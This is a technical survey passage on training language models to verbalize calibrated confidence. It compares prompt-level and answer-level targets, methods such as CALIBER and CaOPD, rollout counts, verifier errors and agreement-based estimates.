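Reinforcement learning gave the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one afterwards. Its initial AUROC of 0.320 means that the model tended to start out more confident on problems it would fail. Once the model had settled on an approach, its confidence quickly separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Distillation gave a useful signal at the start, but late in the solution, confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Supervised fine-tuning kept a steadier difference throughout and worked best for early stopping. On AIME 2024, a set of competition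 problems, stopping weak solutions until only 30% of the token budget remained raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

Using the score only from the part of each solution where it was reliable helped further. For the reinforcement-learning model, Li and colleagues used the last 40% of each solution, and the best variant reached 63.5%, 6.1 points above the plain majority vote. For the distilled model, they used the first 60%, which reduced the harm, but every confidence-based vote still scored below the plain one. They chose these ranges by looking at AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The study covers only mathematics and one model of one size.

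The late reversal after distillation matters for Zhang and colleagues' argument because it occurred with an external teacher. Distillation can evidently make a model more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones even without a privileged context.

In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, RLVR left the model's stated confidence almost unable to separate right answers from wrong ones on mathematics. In the reinforcement-learning result above, however, token probabilities separated correct complete solutions from incorrect ones well. The comparison is loose because the models and training data differ, but it suggests that a model can write 1.0 after every answer while its internal probabilities still distinguish good solutions from bad, and that calibration training can then teach it to state something it already computes.

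## Choosing which probability the model should report

A stated confidence of 0.7 can mean that the model solves this prompt in 70% of its attempts, or that the answer it has just written has a 70% chance of being right. Developers have to decide which meaning to use, because each requires a different training target.

The prompt-level probability is the success rate on prompt $x$, $\mu(x)=\Pr(R=1\mid x)$, where $R$ is the verifier's mark. It is useful before the model starts answering, for example to decide whether to send a question to a larger model. The answer-level probability, $\rho(x,a)=\Pr(R=1\mid x,a)$, also depends on the response $a$, including its reasoning. It helps a user decide whether to rely on the answer.

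A finished answer is already right or wrong, so anyone with the reference answer would put $\rho$, the probability that it is right, at 0 or 1. The model doesn't have the reference answer, so its $\rho$ is the fraction of right answers among responses that show the same signs of quality.

For example, suppose a model uses a careful method on a certain kind of problem half the time and a shortcut the other half. Careful answers are right 90% of the time and shortcut answers 10%. The success rate is 0.5, but no single answer has a 50% chance of being right. Averaging $\rho$ over the model's responses to a prompt always gives $\mu(x)$.

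### Three targets for a number written after the answer

Suppose developers sample $N$ rollouts for a prompt and the verifier gives rollout $i$ the mark $R_i$. The confidence in that rollout can have a group target, an instance target or a hybrid of the two:

$$t_i^{\text{group}}=\hat\mu(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j,\qquad t_i^{\text{inst}}=R_i,\qquad t_i^{\text{hybrid}}=\lambda\hat\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)R_i.$$

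If four of eight rollouts are right, the group target is 0.5 for all eight. The instance target is 1 for the right rollouts and 0 for the wrong ones, and a hybrid with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.75 and 0.25. (Papers differ on which term $\lambda$ multiplies; here it is always the group rate.)

Expected squared error is lowest when the model states the mean of its target, given the text it has when it writes the number. After answering, that text includes the response, so the instance target has mean $\rho$. The group target contains the rollout's own mark once and $N-1$ marks from independent rollouts, which have mean $\mu$. The best numbers to state are therefore

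$$\text{instance: }\rho,\qquad \text{group: }\mu+\frac{\rho-\mu}{N},\qquad \text{hybrid: }\mu+\Bigl(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{N}\Bigr)(\rho-\mu).$$

For a careful answer in the example, $\mu=0.5$ and $\rho=0.9$. With the instance target, the model learns to state 0.9. With eight rollouts, it learns to state 0.55 under the group target and 0.725 under the half-and-half hybrid. As the number of rollouts grows, the last two values approach 0.5 and 0.7, because the answer's own mark counts for less in the group average.

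The table shows the scores the model would get with very large groups if every prompt were like this one:

| Target | Confidence in careful / shortcut answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Hybrid | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Group | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The group target produces the same constant 0.5 as in the ten-question example, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify wrong answers. The hybrid ranks the answers as well as the instance target does, but it makes the model underconfident in careful answers and overconfident in shortcuts.

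These results assume that the model can work out both $\mu$ and $\rho$ from the text. A real model estimates them imperfectly, and how well it does so may matter more than the choice of target.

### Before the answer, the targets differ only in noise

If the model writes its confidence before it starts to reason, the number can depend only on the prompt. The group and instance targets then have the same mean, $\mu(x)$, and the same best confidence. Under squared error, the instance target only adds noise, although Finlay and colleagues describe it as mismatched at this point. With a success rate of 0.5 and 32 rollouts, the group target has a variance of about 0.008, against 0.25 for the single mark used as the instance target. The group target is therefore the better choice, though its sampling error still matters in small groups.

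The hybrid target also has the same mean. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, mixing the group and instance targets leaves the best confidence for each question unchanged. Its fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, uses 50 rollouts per question and $\lambda=0.5$, so if 30 rollouts are correct, the target is 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. However, the proof applies to a prediction made from the question alone, whereas CalibSFT has the model state its confidence after the answer. In that case, the hybrid target moves the best confidence towards the success rate, as the table shows. This may do little lasting harm, since CalibSFT only prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which can then correct its confidence.

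### The hybrid in practice

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the hybrid as the final training target in DCPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They want the stability of the group rate while still giving right and wrong answers to the same prompt somewhat different targets. Their theory assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward is the negative absolute error, which is not proper.

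Absolute error changes what the hybrid teaches because it is lowest at the median of the target, not its mean. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and a large group of rollouts, the half-and-half hybrid target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. The best confidence is therefore 0.75 for any answer more likely right than wrong, whether its chance of being right is 0.6 or 0.99.

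Even so, the hybrid did well when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of eight rollouts and different values of $\lambda$. Average ECE across five mathematics benchmarks was 0.128 with the half-and-half hybrid, 0.138 with the instance target and 0.209 with the group target.

The group target worked well on easier problems but poorly on hard ones. On MATH-500, where the models were right about 90% of the time, it gave the lowest ECE of the three, 0.038. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, where they were right less than a third of the time, its ECE was 0.433, compared with 0.141 for the instance target and 0.130 for the hybrid. Nearly all of that error was overconfidence, possibly because the model had learned to judge difficulty on easier problems and did not recognise how hard the new ones were. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the small difference between the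 instance target and the hybrid could be chance, but the group target's error is too large to be chance.

### CALIBER trains one number for each probability

Instead of blending the two probabilities, Finlay and colleagues ask the model for both. With their method, CALIBER, the model writes a confidence, reasons, answers, and then writes another confidence. The number before the reasoning has the group target and the number after the answer has the instance target. The reward for rollout $i$ is

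$$R_i^{\text{total}}=R_i+F_i+\bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{pre}}-\hat\mu(x))^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{post}}-R_i)^2\bigr],$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. Responses in the wrong format receive none of the other rewards. Training begins with a warm-up stage for the early confidence alone.

One of their examples shows how the two numbers can differ. In the problem, 196 people have flu after two rounds of infection, and the model has to find how many people each person infects per round. The model started with a confidence of 0.8. It then set up the equation $1+x+x^2=196$, found no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.3. The equation leaves out the people the first patient infects in the second round. Including them gives $(1+x)^2=196$, so the answer is 13.

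The experiments used the 7B and 30B models from the earlier comparison with plain RLVR. The training set had 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, chosen so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each at most 70% of the time. Every method started from the same checkpoint and used 32 rollouts per prompt.

The baselines each use a single confidence number. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, gives the number after the answer an instance target. The other three are simplified versions of published methods, marked "lite", so their results do not rank the original methods. On 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, the results were:

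| Method | Position of the number | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after | instance | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | after | group | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | before | group | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | after | hybrid | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | before and after | group, then instance | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

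CALIBER's scores are for the confidence the model states after its answer. At 7B, it had the best ECE, AUROC and Brier score (0.130), and its ECE was less than half that of the next best method. At 30B, its ECE was the lowest by only 0.001. DCPO-lite had a slightly better AUROC at that size, and RLCR had the lowest Brier score (0.110, against CALIBER's 0.115). CALIBER's accuracy was within two percentage points of plain RLVR's at both sizes.

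Finlay and colleagues used these same 1,000 problems to choose which checkpoint of each method to report, which makes all the scores in the table look somewhat better than they should. They kept the chosen checkpoints for the tests on other subjects, so this selection affects those results less.

### Why the group target still ranks answers well

With the 7B model, COREA-lite had a higher AUROC than RLCR, although its target is almost the same for right and wrong answers to a prompt. This happened because AUROC pools answers from many prompts. The model gave three answers to each problem and got about 620 of the 3,000 wrong, which makes roughly 1.5 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer. At most about 1,240 of those pairs, less than 0.1%, come from the same problem. When the two answers come from different problems, a model can do well by giving lower confidence on harder problems.

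Suppose a model solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it states the prompt's success rate after every answer, its AUROC is 0.9, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same prompt the same confidence. The group target gave an AUROC of 0.5 in the earlier example, where all prompts were equally hard.

Many prompts are either easy for a given model or too hard for it. In the data for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 61% of the hybrid targets were exactly 0 or 1, which can happen only when all 50 rollouts for a question are right or all are wrong. For those responses, the group and instance targets are equal.

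A model can also judge difficulty better once it has tried the problem. COREA-lite and CoCA-lite both train on the group rate, but COREA-lite, which states its confidence after the answer, had a much higher AUROC at both sizes. Confidence stated before the answer tends to collapse to a few values if it shares a reward with the other goals from the start, so poor training may explain part of the difference. The three baselines that state confidence after the answer differed by at most 0.04 in AUROC at either size, so their choice of target had a fairly small effect on ranking.

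### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Finlay and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives ECE, with an extra row for a run in which they swapped CALIBER's two targets:

| Method | GPQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B | TriviaQA, 30B | SimpleQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| COREA-lite | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
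| CoCA-lite | 0.387 | 0.130 | 0.661 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Swapped targets | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than every baseline in five of the six tests. DCPO-lite did better on SimpleQA at 30B, where CALIBER remained badly overconfident.

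However, among the methods with a single run of targets, COREA-lite was best at ranking, as measured by AUROC, in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA at 30B, its AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.857 for CALIBER. On GPQA, the 7B model with CALIBER had a Brier score of 0.246. Stating its average accuracy of 0.382 after every answer would have given a better score of 0.236.

### What the swapped targets show

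In the swapped run, the number before the reasoning had the instance target and the number after the answer had the group target. On the familiar mathematics problems, swapping slightly improved the 7B model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024, and its Brier score, from 0.130 to 0.126, but lowered its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.790. With 1,000 problems, sampling error in accuracy alone is about 0.01, so the difference in ECE is too small to show which arrangement is better. At 30B, swapping raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087.

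On unfamiliar questions, swapping gave a higher (worse) ECE in all six comparisons. But it had a better AUROC on GPQA at 7B (0.600 against 0.585) and on SimpleQA at 30B (0.698 against 0.673), and a slightly better Brier score on GPQA at 7B. The results favour matching each number to its own target, most clearly for calibration on unfamiliar questions.

It is less clear that the targets themselves caused the improvement. In both RLCR and COREA-lite, the model states one number after the answer, and the methods differ only in whether that number has an instance or a group target. Each had the lower ECE in four of the eight comparisons across four test sets and two model sizes. The swapped run also had a different training schedule from CALIBER's. It spent 400 steps on the COREA-lite objective, which already trains the number after the answer, and 100 on the full set of rewards. CALIBER's warm-up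 did not train that number and lasted only 100 steps at 30B.

Finlay and colleagues suggest that an explicit estimate of the prompt's difficulty helps the model on unfamiliar questions. The average confidence CALIBER produced before and after the answer gives some support for this at 7B but little at 30B. Each cell shows the mean for right and wrong answers:

| Test set | Before, 7B | After, 7B | Before, 30B | After, 30B |
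|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.785 / 0.626 | 0.835 / 0.545 | 0.936 / 0.912 | 0.868 / 0.646 |
| GPQA | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.466 / 0.408 | 0.890 / 0.888 | 0.648 / 0.504 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 / 0.514 | 0.813 / 0.540 | 0.899 / 0.885 | 0.797 / 0.525 |
| SimpleQA | 0.429 / 0.372 | 0.468 / 0.339 | 0.878 / 0.876 | 0.534 / 0.443 |

The number given after the answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than the early number did on every test set at both sizes, so the model did use its reasoning to revise its confidence. At 7B, the early number also followed difficulty to some extent, and was highest on mathematics and lowest on SimpleQA. At 30B, it averaged between 0.876 and 0.936 on every test set, although accuracy ranged from 82% on mathematics to 5% on SimpleQA. Such a number gives almost no information about whether the model can solve the prompt, so it is hard to see how it could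 explain the 30B model's good calibration on GPQA.

### The cost of a prompt-level target in CaOPD

Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD) as a remedy for overconfidence in distillation. Their prompt asks the model to answer and then give a confidence "regarding your answer", but the training target is the model's success rate on that prompt, which is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. They measure this rate on rollouts sampled separately from the response used for distillation, so that response's own correctness doesn't affect the target even slightly.

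They defend the success rate as an unbiased target, which it is for the prompt-level probability. Their formal condition for calibration is that the average confidence on a prompt equals $\mu(x)$. Answer-level confidence also meets this condition, because $\rho$ averages to $\mu(x)$ over the model's responses. The condition therefore can't be used to choose between prompt-level and answer-level confidence.

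The cost is the information in the answer itself. A wrong answer to a prompt that the model solves seven times in eight would have a confidence of 0.875, even if its reasoning contained an obvious contradiction. If the model learns its targets exactly, stating $\mu$ instead of $\rho$ raises the expected Brier score by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\rho(x,a)-\mu(x))^2\bigr].$$

This is the variance of $\rho$ within prompts. It is 0.16 in the example with the careful method and the shortcut, and zero for prompts that the model always or never solves. Its size in practice therefore depends on how many prompts the model solves only some of the time and on how well the model can recognise its own mistakes.

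CaOPD can still improve the ranking of answers across prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added it to SDFT for Qwen3-8B on tool use, the share of pairs in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. Those pairs mix answers to different prompts, so the gain does not show that the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on the same prompt.

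The group target has a practical advantage in distillation, where the confidence number is part of the training text. An instance target would always be 0.0 or 1.0, so the training text would contain no examples of intermediate confidence. A hybrid would provide intermediate numbers and distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it would also bring back the calibration error that comes from mixing the two probabilities.

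## Estimating the success rate from rollouts

To set a group target, developers must estimate how often the model solves each prompt. Researchers have trained models on such measurements since 2022. Early work measured accuracy over whole types of question, and later work used repeated answers to a single question.

### Methods before 2026

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) divided arithmetic problems into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format. They drew 100 questions from each sub-task and had GPT-3 answer each question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They used the share of correct answers as the confidence label for every answer in that sub-task, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers with these labels.

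Such a label can be badly wrong for a particular question. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might have a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Even so, after training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. Always stating the best constant confidence from the training set gave a worse score of 0.341. On multiplication and division, the constant did just as well as the model (0.153, against 0.155 for the model).

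Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured accuracy on each TriviaQA question by sampling 30 answers. They then trained a value head, an extra output that gives a probability instead of text, to predict whether the model knew the answer. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". If the value head gives "I know" a probability of $q$, its average logarithmic penalty over those copies is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log q-\tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q)$. This is smallest at $q=2/3$, so training moves the value head towards the empirical success rate.

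Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model made very well-calibrated predictions on new TriviaQA questions, but its predictions on other tasks were often poor and mostly too low. Training on three more kinds of task fixed most of this for those tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems still excluded from training, the predictions ranked questions better but went from mostly too low to too high. The researchers also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

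Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used the share of right answers to decide what the model should write. They took 8,000 TriviaQA questions, sampled ten answers to each from Llama 2 chat models, and compared three ways of turning the results into training text:

- Absolute: if the share of right answers reaches a threshold, the model learns to give a right answer. Otherwise it learns to say that it cannot answer.
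- Confidence: the same rule applies, but the answer begins with the measured share, as in "I'm about 90% confident".
- Multisample: all ten responses go into the training data, with a refusal in place of each wrong one.

Models scored higher for refusing questions they would otherwise get wrong and for answering those they could get right. Multisample scored best, while the Confidence method, with confidence stated in words instead of numbers, kept the highest accuracy of the three. SaySelf (Xu et al., 2024) combined constructed confidence targets with written rationales in which the model describes its uncertainty.

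In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) gave each answer its own confidence label. They sampled 100 responses to each of 20,000 questions, merged answers that differed only in punctuation or capital letters, and counted how often each answer occurred. Because these frequencies measure agreement among samples, not accuracy, the researchers converted them into probabilities of being right using isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. They then divided the probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to write the matching phrase after its answer. If 900 of 1,000 samples give the right answer and 100 give a wrong one, the right answer might be labelled "very high confidence" and the wrong one "very low confidence".

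With Llama-3.2-3B on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, this method reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.545 from asking the untrained model for its confidence. Leaving out the isotonic regression lowered AUROC to 0.680. The regression fits a curve that never decreases, so it cannot reverse the order of two answers. Its benefit probably came from placing the boundaries between the five phrases more usefully. Accuracy fell on MMLU, where the same model answered 53.2% of questions correctly after training, compared with 61.3% under ordinary prompting.

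*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the target confidence for a question equal to the model's success rate and estimates that rate from sampled responses, as later methods do.

### From eight rollouts to a target

CaOPD uses this estimate with K = 8. For each prompt, the current model writes eight independent responses without seeing the worked solution. If the verifier marks them 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the target is 5/8 = 0.625. This target replaces the confidence in a separate response used for distillation.

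The standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{K}}.$$

For a true success rate of 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is 0.17 with eight rollouts and 0.09 with 32. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Five right answers out of eight give a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.86, so the target for any one prompt is only a rough estimate of its true success rate.

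The estimate is unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel when a model learns from thousands of prompts. How well they cancel depends on the training method.

### Imitating a noisy target

Noise in the estimated success rates doesn't change which confidence minimizes expected squared error, so even one rollout per prompt (K = 1) can work in principle if there are enough prompts. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to output each number as often as it appears in the training text, so the model learns the spread of the estimates as well as their mean.

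Suppose the training set contains many prompts that the model cannot tell apart, each with a true success rate of 0.6. With K = 1, 60% of the targets are 1.0 and the rest are 0.0, so a model that learns these proportions exactly will always output 1.0 under greedy decoding. With K = 8, the most common target is 0.625, so the model will output 0.625, which is close to the true rate.

If the model samples its confidence instead, the number $Q$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/K$, where $p$ is the true success rate. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $Q$ is independent of $R$ on a given prompt, the expected Brier score is

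$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-R)^2]=p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}=p(1-p)\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{K}\Bigr).$$

For a true rate of 0.6, the values are:

| Rollouts, K | Standard error | Confidence under greedy decoding | Brier score of a sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.5 or 0.75 (tie) | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.625 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.625 | 0.255 |
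| 32 | 0.09 | 0.594 | 0.248 |

Stating 0.6 every time would score 0.240. Sampling the stated confidence from the spread of K-rollout estimates would double the score to 0.480 with K = 1, but raise it by only an eighth, to 0.270, with K = 8.

In general, the most common target is within 1/K of the true rate. With K = 8 it is 1.0 for any true rate above 8/9, so a little overconfidence remains on easy prompts and a little underconfidence on very hard ones. (These thresholds shift slightly when the number takes several tokens to write.)

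Another workaround is to average the numbers the model might write. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues calculated confidence as a weighted sum of the five most probable tokens, using the model's probabilities as weights. In the example with K = 1, this gives 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.0 = 0.6, the correct value. But averaging requires access to token probabilities, and the confidence is no longer the number the model writes.

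More rollouts reduce only the spread in the targets that comes from sampling. Suppose that, among prompts the model cannot tell apart, it always solves 70% and never solves the other 30%. The targets are then 1.0 and 0.0 for any number of rollouts K. With greedy decoding, the model will state 1.0 for all of these prompts, although the calibrated confidence is 0.7.

### How many rollouts are enough

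Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per prompt, and reported the results as curves without a table of values. The number of rollouts hardly affected accuracy. The model remained overconfident with up to four rollouts. With eight, mean confidence was close to accuracy and the strict ranking score was highest, and further rollouts added little. They attribute the failures with few rollouts to coarse targets, since a target estimated from one rollout can only be 0 or 1, while one estimated from eight can take nine different values.

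The calculation for imitation partly supports the choice of eight rollouts. It explains why a single rollout does badly and why going from eight to 32 helps little. But it also predicts most of the improvement by K = 4, where the Brier score has fallen from 0.480 to 0.300. Coarse targets should also cause underconfidence on prompts the model usually fails, as well as overconfidence on those it usually solves, so something else may have kept confidence high at K = 4. The calculation is only approximate for CaOPD, whose distillation loss does not reproduce the targets in exact proportion.

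Eight rollouts are a reasonable default for this method, but supervised methods have generally used more. *Uncertainty Distillation* needs the frequency of each separate answer, including rare ones. In its tests on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, too few samples lowered AUROC considerably, and adding samples helped less as their number grew. Hager and colleagues settled on 1,000 samples per question for their smaller models.

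### Sampling under the conditions of use

A model's success rate depends on its prompt and its sampling settings, importantly the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 therefore shifts probability toward the tokens that were already most probable.

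Zhang and colleagues sample the rollouts for their targets at temperature 1.0 but validate the model at temperature 0.6, where they also exclude the least probable tokens. These are different policies with different success rates. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises that probability to 0.66. If the right answer instead has a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1.0, the same change lowers it to 0.34. A target measured at temperature 1.0 is then too low for questions the model usually gets right and too high for questions it usually gets wrong.

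Long responses involve thousands of such choices, so no simple formula gives the overall effect. In the CaOPD results, the direction of the error differed between the two models, with Qwen3-8B underconfident on average in all four of its in-domain tests and Olmo-3-7B overconfident in all four. A direct test would measure the success rate on the same prompts at both temperatures.

With greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer every time, so its success rate on a prompt is either 0 or 1. Lin and colleagues could use greedy answers because they averaged over many questions instead of repeating one.

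### Keeping targets up to date

A model's success rate changes as it learns. For example, SDPO training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry from 31.0% to 80.6%. If developers had measured success rates only before that training, the confidence targets would have averaged about 0.31, and a model that learned them perfectly would have been underconfident by about 50 percentage points at the end.

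CaOPD therefore remeasures success rates throughout training. The program periodically copies the latest weights to the software that generates responses, samples K new rollouts for each prompt, and calculates the target from that batch alone. The rollouts come from the current student because it must state its own success rate. The teacher uses a separate, slowly updated average of the weights, which keeps its predictions stable.

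CALIBER updates its success-rate estimates during training, using its reinforcement-learning rollouts. Methods that sample only once, before fine-tuning, don't update their estimates when training changes the model's accuracy. *Uncertainty Distillation* is one such method, and training did change accuracy in one of its experiments. A small model reached 52.9% accuracy when the training text contained no wrong answers, but only 44.7% when it contained up to three per question, although the labels came from the same original model in both cases. Including the wrong answers raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757.

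Combining recent rollouts with older ones from a weaker model pushes nearly all the targets down. It can also reduce noise, but random errors tend to cancel across prompts anyway.

### When the verifier is wrong

More rollouts cannot correct a faulty verifier. Suppose it rejects a fraction $\alpha$ of right answers and accepts a fraction $\beta$ of wrong ones. The expected value of the estimate is then

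$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]=(1-\alpha)\mu+\beta(1-\mu).$$

If the verifier rejects one right answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, the average target is 0.9 for a model that is always right and 0.54 for a model that is right 60% of the time. The verifier's mistakes are often concentrated on particular prompts, which is worse. For example, a verifier that always rejects a valid way of writing an answer can give a prompt a target of 0, however many rollouts are sampled.

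Errors in the other direction also occur. Yang and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer and no expression of ignorance, so a response that lists several candidate answers could pass.

An example from Zhang and colleagues' tool-use tests shows how a strict verifier can affect stated confidence. A user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and the reference tool call contains only the book, chapter and verse. The CaOPD model added two optional settings, a Bible translation and a language, and stated a confidence of 0.10. The SDFT model made the same kind of addition but stated 1.00. The verifier marked both calls wrong. Zhang and colleagues present the 0.10 as an honest expression of doubt, and it did predict the verifier's mark well. The prompt told the model to use only input from the user, but someone who wanted the verse might have been satisfied with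 either call. The low confidence may reflect the verifier's strictness more than the chance of a useful result.

A model can also pass a correct verifier by luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, where a random choice is right about three times in four. A model that guessed at random would be correct to state a confidence of about 0.75, since that matches how often its answers will be right, even though the number would be a misleading measure of what the model knows.

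### Prompts that are always or never solved

If a model answers correctly in all eight rollouts, its target is 1.0, even though its true success rate may be lower. A model with a true success rate of 0.9 gets all eight right 43% of the time, but it gets 50 out of 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

One standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so $s$ right answers out of $K$ give a target of $(s+1)/(K+2)$. Eight out of eight becomes 0.9, and five out of eight becomes 0.6. This is the best estimate if every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common among prompts. If many prompts have success rates close to 0 or 1, the correction pulls their targets too far towards the middle.

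Such prompts seem to be common, since 61% of the targets in the CalibSFT data are exactly 0 or 1. To keep these two values from dominating training, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* draws an equal number of responses for each target value. With 50 rollouts and equal weight on the group and instance targets, there are 100 possible values, so without rounding the two extremes would make up 2% of the examples.

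Balancing also changes how often each confidence is right in the training data, so the targets no longer reflect the model's ordinary distribution of successes. The paper reports that calibration remained comparable, but CalibSFT has a later stage that could correct any distortion. A method that ends with fine-tuning does not.

In SDPO, the teacher has no worked solution for a prompt if none of the eight rollouts succeeds. But dropping these prompts would remove every target of 0 from the training data and leave the model with too few examples of low confidence.

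### The cost of the estimate

CaOPD needs no extra rollouts when used with SDPO, because it averages the verifier's scores on responses that SDPO already samples. GRPO-based methods don't need extra rollouts either.

SDFT normally samples one response per prompt, so adding eight rollouts for the confidence target raises the total to nine. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra time as modest because the rollouts run in parallel, but the timing chart they cite compares CaOPD with SDPO, where the rollouts are already available. With 32 prompts per training step, SDFT would need 256 additional responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long. *Uncertainty Distillation* generates its responses before fine-tuning begins, using 2 million for each of its two main datasets.

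Zhang and colleagues suggest saving rollouts by stopping early when the first few marks agree. This would make the model slightly overconfident on easy prompts and slightly underconfident on hard ones. Suppose the program samples four rollouts, stops if all four marks are the same, and otherwise continues to eight. For a prompt with a true success rate of 0.9, it would use 5.4 rollouts on average, about a third fewer than if it always sampled eight, but the average target would rise to 0.93. For a prompt with a true rate of 0.1, the average target would fall to 0.07.

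## Building a target when answers cannot be checked automatically

Estimating a success rate requires a verifier, and many tasks don't have one. No program can reliably grade a summary, a piece of legal advice or an answer to an open research question. Developers can still sample several rollouts and compare them, but this only shows how consistent the model's answers are.

### Grouping answers by meaning

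To measure agreement, a program must first decide which answers count as the same. It can compare letters on a multiple-choice question and check two formulas for equality in mathematics. For free text, the usual test is whether each answer implies the other, and another language model often makes that judgement. The agreement rate is then the share of rollouts in the largest group:

$$\hat s(x)=\max_a\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k\equiv a].$$

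The choice of judge affects calibration error. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) calculated confidence from how eight sampled answers fell into groups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average expected calibration error (ECE) over four question-answering datasets was 0.095 when GPT-4.1 nano grouped the answers and 0.200 when a program grouped them by shared words.

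Language-model judges also make mistakes. One question asks for the last English monarch overthrown before the election of 1690. A Llama model gave the reference answer, James II, all eight times, but the judge marked five of those answers wrong. The model's confidence came out at 0.571, so the judge must also have split the eight answers into more than one group.

### Where agreement and accuracy diverge

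Even with perfect grouping, agreement can differ from the success rate. Here are five possible outcomes for a prompt with eight rollouts:

| Rollouts | Agreement rate | Empirical success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right | 1 | 1 |
| 5 right, 3 with the same wrong answer | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3 right, 5 with different wrong answers | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 right, 5 with the same wrong answer | 0.625 | 0.375 |
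| 8 with the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

If all the right answers fall into one group, the largest group is at least as big as that one, so agreement is never lower than the success rate. It is higher when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. A model trained on agreement would learn to state a confidence of 1.0 on the prompts in the last row, where it is always wrong.

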